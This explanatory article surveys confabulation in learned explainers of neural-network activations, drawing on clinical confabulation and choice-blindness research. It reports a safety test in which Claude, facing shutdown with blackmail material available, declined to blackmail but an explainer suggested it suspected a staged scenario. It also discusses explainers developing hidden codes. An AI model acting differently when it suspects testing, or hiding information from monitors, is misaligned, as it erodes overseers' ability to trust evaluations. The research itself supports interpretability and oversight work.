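# Confabulation in AI models that explain another network's internal state

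## What is a learned explainer, and what counts as confabulation?

A learned explainer is a language model that takes in the internal state of another neural network, called the target model, and describes that state in ordinary language. Researchers build explainers because the internal state consists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and because the target model's own output may not reveal everything it represents. The explainer's text is fluent whether or not the numbers support it. A fluent statement that they do not support is a confabulation, a term borrowed from medicine, where it refers to false accounts that patients give in good faith.

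### From text to activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions, so the numbers at "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The second, a multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately and often supplies facts learned in training.

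Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, and every later layer works from that total. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the total after layer ℓ as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

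Here h₀ is the list of numbers the token started with, and aₖ and mₖ are what attention and the perceptron added at layer k. An activation is this total at one layer and one token position, typically a list of several thousand numbers in current models.

A single number usually doesn't stand for one concept, such as "blue". Individual neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents far more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction that runs across the whole list and letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed meanings can arise without it. In the residual stream, the architecture also doesn't single out individual places in the list, so there is no reason to expect a concept's direction to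 line up with any of them. Some of what a network represents may also have no natural name in English, which would limit any method that answers in English.

### Three families of explainer

The simplest kind of explainer needs no training. A researcher runs the target model on a text, copies an activation, and substitutes it for the activation of a placeholder token in a different prompt designed to elicit a description. The model then continues as though the placeholder had been a passage of text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) set out the general scheme. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) used prompts as simple as a placeholder followed by a request to repeat the previous message. In *Patchscopes*, activations for the last token of "Alexander the Great", taken from successive layers, produced descriptions first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression,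 and only later of Alexander.

An activation oracle is an explainer trained to answer a user's questions about activations, an approach called LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give their oracle a prompt that names the layer, marks where the activations go in, and ends with a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. In one test, the target model has been trained to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The researchers take activations from the target model and ask the oracle what the word is.

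A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that describes an activation without being given a question. The verbalizer turns the activation into a few short paragraphs for a person to read, and the reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two models together and score them on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

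### Four things a sentence may be true of

Suppose a target model receives this message: "My grandfather was born in Sydney, the capital of Australia. Please write a short poem for his birthday." An explainer takes an activation from the end of the message and produces the following account. (Message and account are both made up for illustration.)

"A user wants a birthday poem for a grandfather who is turning eighty. The user calls Sydney the capital of Australia, but the capital is Canberra. The model has noticed the mistake and will leave the capital out of the poem to spare the user's feelings."

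It reads well, and a hurried reader would probably accept all of it. But its claims answer to different things.

| A claim may be true of | What would settle it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the input text | reading the message | The user calls Sydney the capital. |
| the activation | knowing what the numbers represent at that layer and token | The model has noticed the mistake. |
| the computation that drives behaviour | changing the internal state and watching the output | It will leave the capital out to spare the user's feelings. |
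| the world | an atlas | The capital is Canberra. |

In the Sydney example, the claim accurately reports what the message says, but the message is wrong. An explainer should reproduce the error, because silently correcting it would mean describing a text the target model never received.

The claim about Canberra is the reverse case, because it is true but appears nowhere in the message. Whether it belongs in the explanation depends on whether the activation carries it. The explainer is itself a language model, so it could have supplied the capital from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with a person called Alice. An explainer asked for Alice's country of origin might recover only the input text from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge. They want explainers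 to provide privileged information, meaning information about the target model that nobody could get from its input text alone, and even an entirely true explanation may contain none.

The claim that the model "has noticed the mistake" is about the activation, and it can be wrong if the explainer draws a conclusion that the target model did not. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in its account of activation oracles. A target model may represent several properties of a user without ever combining them into the prediction that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics could combine them itself. "The model thinks the user is Irish" would then be false of the activation, even though the activation contains all the properties behind the guess and the user may well be Irish.

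Even if the activation does contain a signal that Sydney is wrong, the remark about the user's feelings may still be false. Activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues point out in discussing simpler readout tools. The poem may omit the capital because birthday poems seldom mention capitals. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the signal and see whether the poem changes.

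The remaining claim is that the grandfather is turning eighty. The message gives no age, so a reader who checks it will call the claim an invention. That is usually right, but the target model might already have chosen an age while preparing the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar case when they applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which was not in the text. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words, converted the edit into a change in activation, and applied that change to the target model. The rhyme changed accordingly in roughly half the attempts, so the rabbit was a plan, or at least an influence on the next line. But a few lines away, in the same style, the same explanation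 invented a phrase about "wearing my white jacket" and quoted it as part of the prompt.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes most of these distinctions too. It separates truths about the input conversation, truths about the hidden state, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model plans or intends. Only truths about the conversation can be checked without already having access to what the model knows, but people who monitor models mostly want to know about plans and intentions.

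A claim in an explanation has source support if it is true of the input text, and it is faithful if it is true of what the target model represents or computes. Usage varies in the literature. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), for instance, applies "faithfulness" to individual claims and explicitly does not use it to mean that an explanation describes the model's downstream computation. It also points out that wording can be grounded but false, meaning that the reconstructor relies on the words to rebuild the activation even though what they state is untrue.

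### Confabulation and its neighbours

A confabulation is a fluent, sincere-sounding statement that the explainer's evidence, the activation, does not support. Confabulations are usually false, but the flaw is the lack of support, so a true statement can also be a confabulation. For example, an explainer that makes up the detail that a grandfather is turning eighty has confabulated even if the detail turns out to be true.

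Nobody has a complete list of what a given activation supports, so researchers use a proxy. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split each explanation into single claims and have a language model check them against the source text. The model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and the last two count as contextual confabulation. They note that this measures support in the source text and leaves open how well an explanation describes the model's internal computation. In the couplet example, a strict comparison with the text could count the rabbit as an invention. The text is still the right standard for claims about what the text says, and most of the available measurements concern such claims.

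In one example of confabulation, the source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the sentence is about somebody's actual name, but it gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, though the sound of the real surname partly survives.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA's false claims are usually related to the context, so it would be misleading to think of confabulation as random error. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA produced the claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of a real dynasty that the text did not mention. A casual reader could miss this error because it fits the subject, whereas any reader would notice a random one, such as a Korean dynasty in the explanation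 of a cake recipe. The false claim also carries some information, since someone who knew only the explanation would guess the subject of the text correctly.

Confabulation also differs from lying, which means asserting something you believe is false. Calling an explanation confabulated doesn't imply that the explainer believes something else, and an explainer can confabulate about an honest target model. The opposite case, where the explainer is accurate and the target model conceals something, matters more in practice. For example, the Taboo model is designed to withhold its secret word, and an explainer that names the word is reporting correctly. Deception by the target model and confabulation by the explainer are failures of different networks, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

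NLAs could also fail by developing a hidden code. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, and the reconstruction score doesn't require the text passed between them to mean what an English reader would take it to mean. The text could therefore let the reconstructor recover the activation accurately while telling a person nothing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine an extreme case in which the text is gibberish and every token stands for some direction in the activation. In early experiments without a preliminary stage of supervised training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving.

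A code of this kind should break when someone rewords the message. To test this, the same researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite the explanations of one publicly released NLA and also found hardly any loss. In the NLAs studied so far, then, the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information used for reconstruction, so false statements such as the one about the white jacket are unlikely to be code for something true.

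### Plausible is not the same as faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its output. Šekrst and Geld take this distinction from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg and apply it to their own example. An explainer reports that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The addition is highly plausible because a considerate person would do the same. If the explainer had instead added that the model was estimating the reader's social class, most readers would have rejected the claim at once, with no more evidence than they had for accepting the first one. Distinguishing between the two claims would require intervening on the state.

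Faithful accounts can be implausible too. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, although little in the prompt pointed that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up on this and found faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. A reader who filtered explanations by plausibility might have discarded this one.

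Plausibility is especially weak evidence that an explainer is right, because producing plausible text is what language models do best. Chen and colleagues noticed the simplest form of this problem while developing SelfIE. An explainer could produce the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" whether the activation contained the whole idea or only Mount Everest. In the second case, the model would have completed the sentence as it would any sentence about a famous mountain.

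All this matters more because people use explainers to look for beliefs and motives that a model does not state, rather than to summarise texts they can read for themselves. The lay summary of *Activation Oracles* gives "What is this model's hidden goal?" as a sample question. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether NLAs can reveal knowledge that a model has not expressed, show that a hint misled it, or detect fabrications it does not disclose.

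Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety test in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Claude declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test, but the NLA explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If the explanation is faithful, Claude's good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. But the scenario is contrived, and almost any capable language model asked to comment on it might produce the same sentence. The transcript isn't enough to tell which reading is right, so the researchers looked for other evidence.

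## What do clinical cases show about fluent but ungrounded self-explanation?

For more than a century, neurologists have seen patients who give sincere, well-formed accounts of their own lives that bear little relation to what happened. Often nothing in the account itself reveals the error. Psychologists have since found something similar in healthy people who explain their choices. This older evidence is useful because someone besides the speaker often knew the truth, either a relative or an experimenter who had arranged the cause.

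### Confabulation in the clinic

HW was a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal lobe damage after a brain haemorrhage. Moscovitch's *Confabulation* reproduces an interview in which he said that he had been married for about four months and, a few questions later, that he had four children, the eldest 32. HW laughed at this, and when the interviewer asked how it was possible, he explained that he and his wife had adopted them. He had been married to the same woman for over 30 years, and the children were their own. Moscovitch calls the claim about four months a primary confabulation, because HW gave it as a straightforward answer to a question. The adoption story was a secondary confabulation, which HW probably produced to reconcile his first answer with something he still knew.

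A contradiction like HW's is easy to spot. But Moscovitch notes that the story is just as often coherent and fairly ordinary, and then clinicians find the error only by asking friends and relatives or comparing the story with what the patient said at other times.

Many of the early cases of confabulation came from Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient, C, who entered a London hospital in the early 2000s believing that the year was 1976 and that he was 42, when he was 61. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because the brother had emigrated, but the brother was visiting him every week. After about ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there for two days. Much of what C said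 was misplaced in time rather than made up. For example, his claim to have worked as an aircraft technician the previous year would have been true 30 years earlier.

According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, clinicians usually divide confabulations into two types, using terms Kopelman introduced in the 1980s. Provoked confabulations are responses to questions that test the patient's memory, while spontaneous ones occur without such a prompt. Kopelman reports that the spontaneous type usually subsides within three years, often leaving only occasional provoked errors. In one of his studies, these errors persisted in half of the Korsakoff patients.

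Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested whether spontaneous confabulation is a more severe form of the same disorder as provoked confabulation. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia and measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words each patient produced when recalling a list. Spontaneous confabulation is harder to establish because an examiner can never rule out having prompted it, so they counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient had at some point acted on a false belief.

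The two types of confabulation occurred separately in some patients. One woman produced no false words in the list test, but she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to go home and feed her little boy, though her children were adults. Another woman produced 37 false words, many of them left over from other tests, yet she knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation. So a patient's performance on one type is a poor guide to the other, and a test based on questions would have missed the first woman's confabulation.

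Patients can confabulate about their movements and perceptions as well as their memories. Some people with a paralysed left arm deny the paralysis, a condition called anosognosia, and say they didn't move the arm because they have arthritis or are tired of following the doctor's commands. In Anton's syndrome, patients who are blind or nearly blind insist that they can see, and some describe in detail a person they believe they are looking at when nobody is there. When surgeons make a patient's arm move by stimulating her cortex, she may say that she felt like stretching it.

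### What makes a claim a confabulation?

Specialists haven't settled on a definition of confabulation, given the range of cases. In the *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the subject, Hirstein (2009) criticizes each part of the traditional definition, a false report about a memory. Patients who deny that they are blind aren't reporting memories. Some patients confabulate by pointing or drawing, which stretches the word "report". A confabulation can also happen to be true. A Korsakoff patient who has named the wrong day four times may say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, and it would be arbitrary to treat this answer as different in kind from the other four. Moscovitch's phrase "honest lying" avoids the restriction to memory, but Hirstein objects that it would include every honest mistake.

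Hirstein's own definition, from the book *Brain Fiction* (2005), has six conditions. A person, Jan, confabulates that something is so if and only if:

1. Jan claims that it is so.
2. Jan believes it.
3. The thought is ill-grounded.
4. Jan does not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. Jan should know that it is ill-grounded.
6. Jan is confident.

Falsity is not on the list, so a lucky guess can count, as with the grandfather's invented age.

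The fifth condition is the most disputed. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti and the psychologist Rochelle Cox object that "ought" implies "can", a point Bortolotti repeats in an online discussion of *Confabulatory explanations*. If brain damage has left a patient unable to access the relevant evidence, it is odd to say that the patient should have known better. Hirstein's condition can be read more mildly, as a statement about what Jan would do if the brain systems that check her claims were working properly. On that reading it assigns no blame, but it does assume a normal state from which the patient has departed.

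### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

The clearest demonstration of an ungrounded explanation comes from people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. After this operation, each hemisphere sees only the opposite half of the visual field when the eyes are still and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

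*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes tests that showed words to one hemisphere at a time in a split-brain patient called P.S. He fixed his eyes on a dot while a projector flashed words to the left or right of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to shift his gaze to them. When a word reached only the right hemisphere, P.S. could not say what it was, which confirmed that the speaking hemisphere did not have it. But he could answer questions about it by arranging Scrabble letters, which the researchers had not seen any other split-brain patient do. The two hemispheres sometimes gave different answers. When the question about his preferred job went to the right hemisphere, P.S. spelled "automobile race", but he usually said aloud that he would be a draftsman.

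In a test that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux published in 1978, a split-brain patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and the right hemisphere saw a snow scene. The patient then chose matching pictures from a set of cards. Both hemispheres could see all of the cards, according to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*. The right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, pointed to a chicken, and the left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, pointed to a shovel.

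When the experimenters asked why, the patient replied that the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" (Gazzaniga's wording, on a page hosted by The Planetary Society).

Half of this answer is correct. The claw did go with the chicken, and the speaking hemisphere had seen both. It had not seen the snow, but it could see the left hand resting on a shovel and knew what people generally do with shovels, so it could give a sensible reason. The patient gave the informed and uninformed halves in one sentence, with no change of tone.

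The experimenters knew the patient's explanation was wrong because they had arranged the cause. They had shown a picture of snow only to the hemisphere that controlled the left hand, so the hemisphere that spoke never saw it. Someone who heard only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

A single trial doesn't prove that the right hemisphere chose the shovel because of the snow, although that is by far the most likely explanation. It is more certain that the speaking hemisphere couldn't have known the reason. Even if the right hemisphere had been thinking about chicken sheds, the speaking hemisphere's explanation would still have been a guess.

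Gazzaniga called the system that produces these explanations "the interpreter" and thought it produced everyone's ordinary sense of why they act. That is a large generalization from patients with a severed corpus callosum and a history of epilepsy.

### The reasons healthy people give

The best-known evidence that the step may be justified comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had affected them when asked directly.

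Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation consult general beliefs about what makes a person prefer one thing to another and report whichever seems to fit, rather than observing the cause by introspection. Part of their evidence was that observers who knew the situation but had not made the choice tended to give the same reasons as the people who had. The choosers' reports therefore contained little that an outsider couldn't have supplied. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of explainers that convey no privileged information.

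Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978, in a critique Šekrst and Geld summarise, that Nisbett and Wilson compared what individuals said with an effect that shows up only across a group. The group's preference for the right-hand side shows that position influenced some shoppers, but not which ones. A shopper who would have chosen the same pair anywhere on the table was right to deny that its position mattered.

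Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) recorded people's choices separately from their explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions voiced later. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. One participant said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

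Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared the wording of explanations for swapped and unswapped choices and found few systematic differences. The participants, task and question were the same for both, so the comparison was well suited to detecting a recognisable style of invention, if there was one.

Choice blindness, as the researchers named the effect, shows that people will sincerely justify a choice they never made, but their reasons for the other twelve choices could still have been at least partly accurate. Rebouillat and colleagues (2021), whose study Šekrst and Geld also describe, used a brain–computer interface and found that participants' reports depended on both internal evidence about their decision and the feedback they received afterwards. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, and participants could be highly confident even when their reports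 were wrong. People's explanations of their own choices are probably partly grounded in this way, rather than purely invented.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can reliably report information they are attending to while they do a task, such as the intermediate sums in mental arithmetic. Explaining why they did something requires a further inference, which can be wrong even if they accurately report everything they attended to. For example, someone may correctly recall looking at the price but be mistaken that it determined their choice. In a meta-analysis of 94 studies, Fox and colleagues (2011) found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately people performed a task, but instructions to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance. Asking people for reasons can therefore alter the thinking they are trying to explain.

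The way people are questioned can also help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but, for some of the choices, had a trained interviewer guide participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right kind of effort. A more modest explanation is that describing a choice at length strengthened participants' memory of which face they had chosen. That memory would be enough to notice a swap, even if they didn't know why they had chosen the face. Still, the result counts against the view that a failure to detect a swap proves the information is gone.

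### Why not just say "I don't know"?

Researchers have proposed three main kinds of cause: a need to fill gaps, a failure of retrieval and a failure of checking.

Gap-filling is the oldest and most intuitive of these. At the start of the twentieth century, Karl Bonhoeffer described confabulations of embarrassment, which patients use to cover up what they can't remember, and in 1994 the standard American psychiatric manual still described confabulation as a way of filling gaps in memory. Schnider and colleagues tried to test the idea by asking about things that don't exist, so that everyone would have a gap. They mixed 15 such questions, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", with 15 questions about real things. On average, healthy controls answered 0.8 of the fake questions, amnesic patients without spontaneous confabulation answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2.

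The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Schnider and colleagues concluded that neither type of confabulation comes from an indiscriminate tendency to fill gaps. But only five spontaneous confabulators took this test. Two answered none of the fake questions, while two others answered more than any control did. A test of so few people could easily fail to detect a tendency that exists in some patients.

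Other evidence supports their conclusion, though. Moscovitch observes that the most common error among confabulating patients is to give no answer at all, which is hard to reconcile with a general need to say something. Kopelman's patient C invented answers to five questions about his past designed to elicit "I don't know", compared with an average of two for healthy controls. But a patient with frontal damage whom Kopelman classed as non-confabulating also answered five.

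Moscovitch attributes confabulation to a problem with retrieval. Some memories come to mind automatically in response to a cue, while others take a deliberate search, in which a person works out where the answer might be and then judges whether the result makes sense. Moscovitch argues that damage to this deliberate process leaves patients with whatever comes to mind automatically and little ability to evaluate it.

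In a review of the field, Schnider (2003) thinks that patients who confabulate spontaneously fail to suppress memories irrelevant to the present. His evidence comes from a picture test that he and his colleagues ran twice, an hour apart. In each run, participants had to say which pictures had already appeared in that run. Every picture was familiar by the second run, so to do well participants had to sense whether they remembered it from that run or from an hour earlier. Every spontaneous confabulator had a larger rise in false alarms from the first run to the second than any other patient or any control. The researchers also followed eight patients over five years, and those who stopped confabulating were the ones whose performance on the second run returned to normal.

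The same test didn't predict provoked confabulation. Patients who produced more false words in the list test also tended to recall more correct words and to be more fluent in a word-generation test. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients search their damaged memories more widely and so retrieve more material, both true and false.

In *Brain Fiction*, Hirstein argues that confabulation requires two failures. Langdon, reviewing the book in *Confabulation and delusion*, calls them a knowledge error and a checking error. Hirstein emphasizes the checking error. A patient with only the knowledge error would notice that a memory or perception was missing and would say so. Patients with damage towards the back of the memory system, for instance to the hippocampus, do freely admit that they can't remember, while confabulators typically have damage to the frontal lobes as well.

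Schnider and colleagues found, however, that standard tests of frontal function didn't separate spontaneous confabulators from other amnesic patients. Moscovitch had already suggested that such a result might mislead, because the usual tests are sensitive to damage on the outer side of the frontal lobes, while confabulation more often follows damage to the lower middle part.

These accounts fit different cases, so they conflict less than they seem to. Confusion between past and present explains the woman with the suitcase but not the shopper with the stockings, who had no brain damage and no sense of a gap to fill. For healthy people, the most plausible account remains Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that general beliefs substitute for missing evidence. It also seems the most useful for understanding explainers.

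### What carries over to a learned explainer

The most obvious similarity is that the explanations are fluent and express no doubt. The patient's sentence about the shovel and the explanations of swapped photographs contained no hesitation that would have marked the invented part. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found the same in language models that explained their own decisions on two technical tasks. Their explanations were coherent on both tasks, but on one the models often succeeded for reasons other than those they gave, and on the other they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. An explainer that reads activations has a different job, but it produces text in the same way, so there is little reason to expect its style to reveal the invented parts any better.

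Patients and AI models both fill gaps with general knowledge. The speaking hemisphere drew on general knowledge about chickens, and the NLA studied by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew on general knowledge of Korean history when it named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned. The study by Rebouillat and colleagues suggests how explanations might combine evidence and guesswork. If they rely more on outside information as the internal evidence weakens, a single explanation can be accurate where the activation is informative and generic where it is not.

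Confabulation also depends on the question. Hirstein notes that pressing healthy people for an answer after they have said they don't remember is a powerful way to produce false memories. Questions to an activation oracle can apply similar pressure. "What is this model's hidden goal?" presupposes that there is one, and an explainer trained to answer questions may name one even if the model has none. An NLA gets no such question, but it still has to produce a few paragraphs of text.

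In all of these studies, observers detected the error only because they knew the correct answer. HW's doctors had his records, and Johansson and colleagues knew which photograph each person had picked. Researchers can check an explainer in a similar way by using an implant, a fact or goal that they have put into the target model.

Unlike a patient, who explains himself, an explainer describes a different network. Even the split-brain patient's left hemisphere shared a body and a past with the right, and could watch what the left hand did. An explainer has only the activations it receives, any question it is asked, and what it learned in training. It took no part in the computation it describes and has no memory of it. Šekrst and Geld, who argue that NLA explanations identify a state without explaining it, therefore conclude that Ericsson and Simon's rules for human reports can't simply be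 applied to explainers. Those rules depend on what a person was attending to during a task, and an explainer did not perform the task.

This also limits what better questioning can achieve. Petitmengin's interviewers could direct participants back to their own experience, whereas an explainer has only the activation it was given. Further questions may draw out more of what that activation contains, but to get information it lacks, a researcher has to supply activations from other layers or tokens.

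Half of Hirstein's conditions concern what the speaker believes, knows or feels sure of. Researchers can ask whether an activation supports an explainer's claims without settling whether the explainer has beliefs, so the comparison should rest on the condition that the claim is ill-grounded. Hirstein's fifth condition also fits badly, because it assumes a checking system that would normally have caught the error, and an explainer may never have had one. In this respect, an explainer resembles the healthy shopper more than the Korsakoff patient, whose damage clinicians can sometimes see on a scan.

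Researchers can repeat tests more easily on an explainer than on people. Each of Johansson's participants could be fooled by a given pair of faces only once, and any suspicion affected later trials. An explainer can describe the same activation a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, and a researcher can alter the activation slightly and ask again.

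## How are explainers trained, and where can invention enter?

An explainer starts as an ordinary language model, and researchers then shape its behavior with prompts, examples and rewards. Any of these can lead it to write things that the activation does not support. The table lists five ways this can happen and the methods each one affects.

| Entry point for invention | Patchscopes and SelfIE | Activation oracles | NLAs |
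|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sense of how a text usually continues | yes | yes | yes |
| A prompt or question that suggests an answer | yes | yes | slightly, since the prompt never changes |
| Training answers that the activation does not contain | no training | yes | yes, in the first stage |
| A teacher model's guesses used as correct answers | no training | yes | yes, in the first stage |
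| A reward with no direct penalty for false additions | no training | no reward | yes, in the second stage |

### Inserting an activation into another prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE involve no training. The researcher only copies an activation from one run of a model into a placeholder in a second run, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues write as

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

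The copied activation comes from layer ℓ and position i of the first run, and it replaces the one at layer ℓ* and position i* of the second run. The function f can leave the activation unchanged or convert it for use in a different model. The second run then continues normally from layer ℓ* and produces text.

The prompt around an inserted activation determines what kind of text the model produces. To find out which word an activation stands for, Ghandeharioun and colleagues list random words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, so that the model will probably copy whatever the activation represents when it is inserted next. To get a description, they give three names, each with a short description, and insert the activation where a fourth name would go. To extract a fact, they write "The largest city in x" and replace x with the activation for "States" in "United States".

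Suppose the model continues with "New York City". The activation may already have contained the city, or it may have contained only the country, and the later layers of the second run added the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information. Their method guarantees only that nothing else from the source text enters the second run. In one example, the activation for "Diana, Princess of Wales" produced "Country in the United Kingdom" at the first two layers. By the sixth layer, the description included Diana's dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work. The activation evidently identified her by then, but a model that knows who Diana was could write those details from her name alone.

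In SelfIE, Chen and colleagues repeat the placeholder five times, overwrite all five copies at the third layer, and start the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". This opening commits the model to a summary even if the activation holds very little. To pick out words that the model added by running on, as in the Mount Everest example, they score each word by how much the activation raises its probability:

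$$\text{relevance}_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

The symbol I stands for the prompt, t with subscript <i for the words already written, and h for the activation. Once "Mount Everest" has been written, "tourist attraction" is probably about as likely without the activation as with it, so it should score near zero. A high score means that a word depends on the activation, but the word may still describe the activation wrongly, because an activation can also trigger a wrong association.

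The wording of the prompt can affect the explanation as much as the activation does. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a test that averaged a small model's activations over a scientific document and inserted the average into two prompts. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt was "The following is a scientific abstract.", the continuation contained some information about the topic. But that prompt already told the model the genre, so a continuation that merely sounded scientific would not be evidence of anything in the activation.

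Published accuracy figures for Patchscopes can also overstate how dependable it would be in use. In the test of factual knowledge, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the activation at each layer in turn and counted a success if any output contained the right answer. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which output to believe.

### Training on questions and answers

Activation oracles get practice at reading activations before anyone relies on them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, put an instruction in front of an ordinary message and save the target model's activations as it processes the text. The instruction might be to talk like a pirate, for example. A GPT model then writes questions and answers about the instruction, and a copy of the target model learns to give those answers when it receives the activations and the question. Training of this kind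 minimises the usual language-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid h, q, a_{<t})$$

Here q is the question, h stands for the activations, and aₜ is the t-th token of the reference answer.

Nobody can read the correct answer directly off an activation, so the reference answer comes from the text. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* therefore calls the training data "pseudo-labeled". According to Barez and colleagues, a proprietary language model writes the instructions, questions and answers, so all the training data reflects that model's predictions of what the activations should contain.

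Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce a training example in which a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the reference answer is that it presents such paradoxes, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The paradoxes are in the transcript, but the GPT model seems to have added the part about curiosity. The explainer lowers its loss by learning to add similar embellishments.

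Karvonen and colleagues combine these questions with two other kinds of training task, for about a million examples in total. The first turns seven existing datasets of labelled text into yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In the second, which needs no labels, the oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict 1 to 20 of the tokens before or after them.

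Their oracle receives each activation v at a placeholder in an early layer, where the researchers add it to the numbers already there:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The formula rescales the activation to the magnitude of the placeholder's vector, preserving only the activation's direction. When the researchers overwrote the placeholder at this layer instead, the size of the activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

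All these exercises can teach guessing, because the loss is lowest when the oracle gives each answer its true probability given the question and the activations. If the activations contain nothing about the assistant's tone, that probability is how often the answer occurs with questions of that sort. Suppose 60% of the answers about tone are "Formal and professional". The ideal oracle will then give this answer 60% of the time, in the same words it would use if the activations did reveal the tone. Replying "I can't tell" would increase the loss unless some of the reference answers were also "I can't tell". Karvonen and colleagues confirm that they did not train their oracles to express uncertainty and that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

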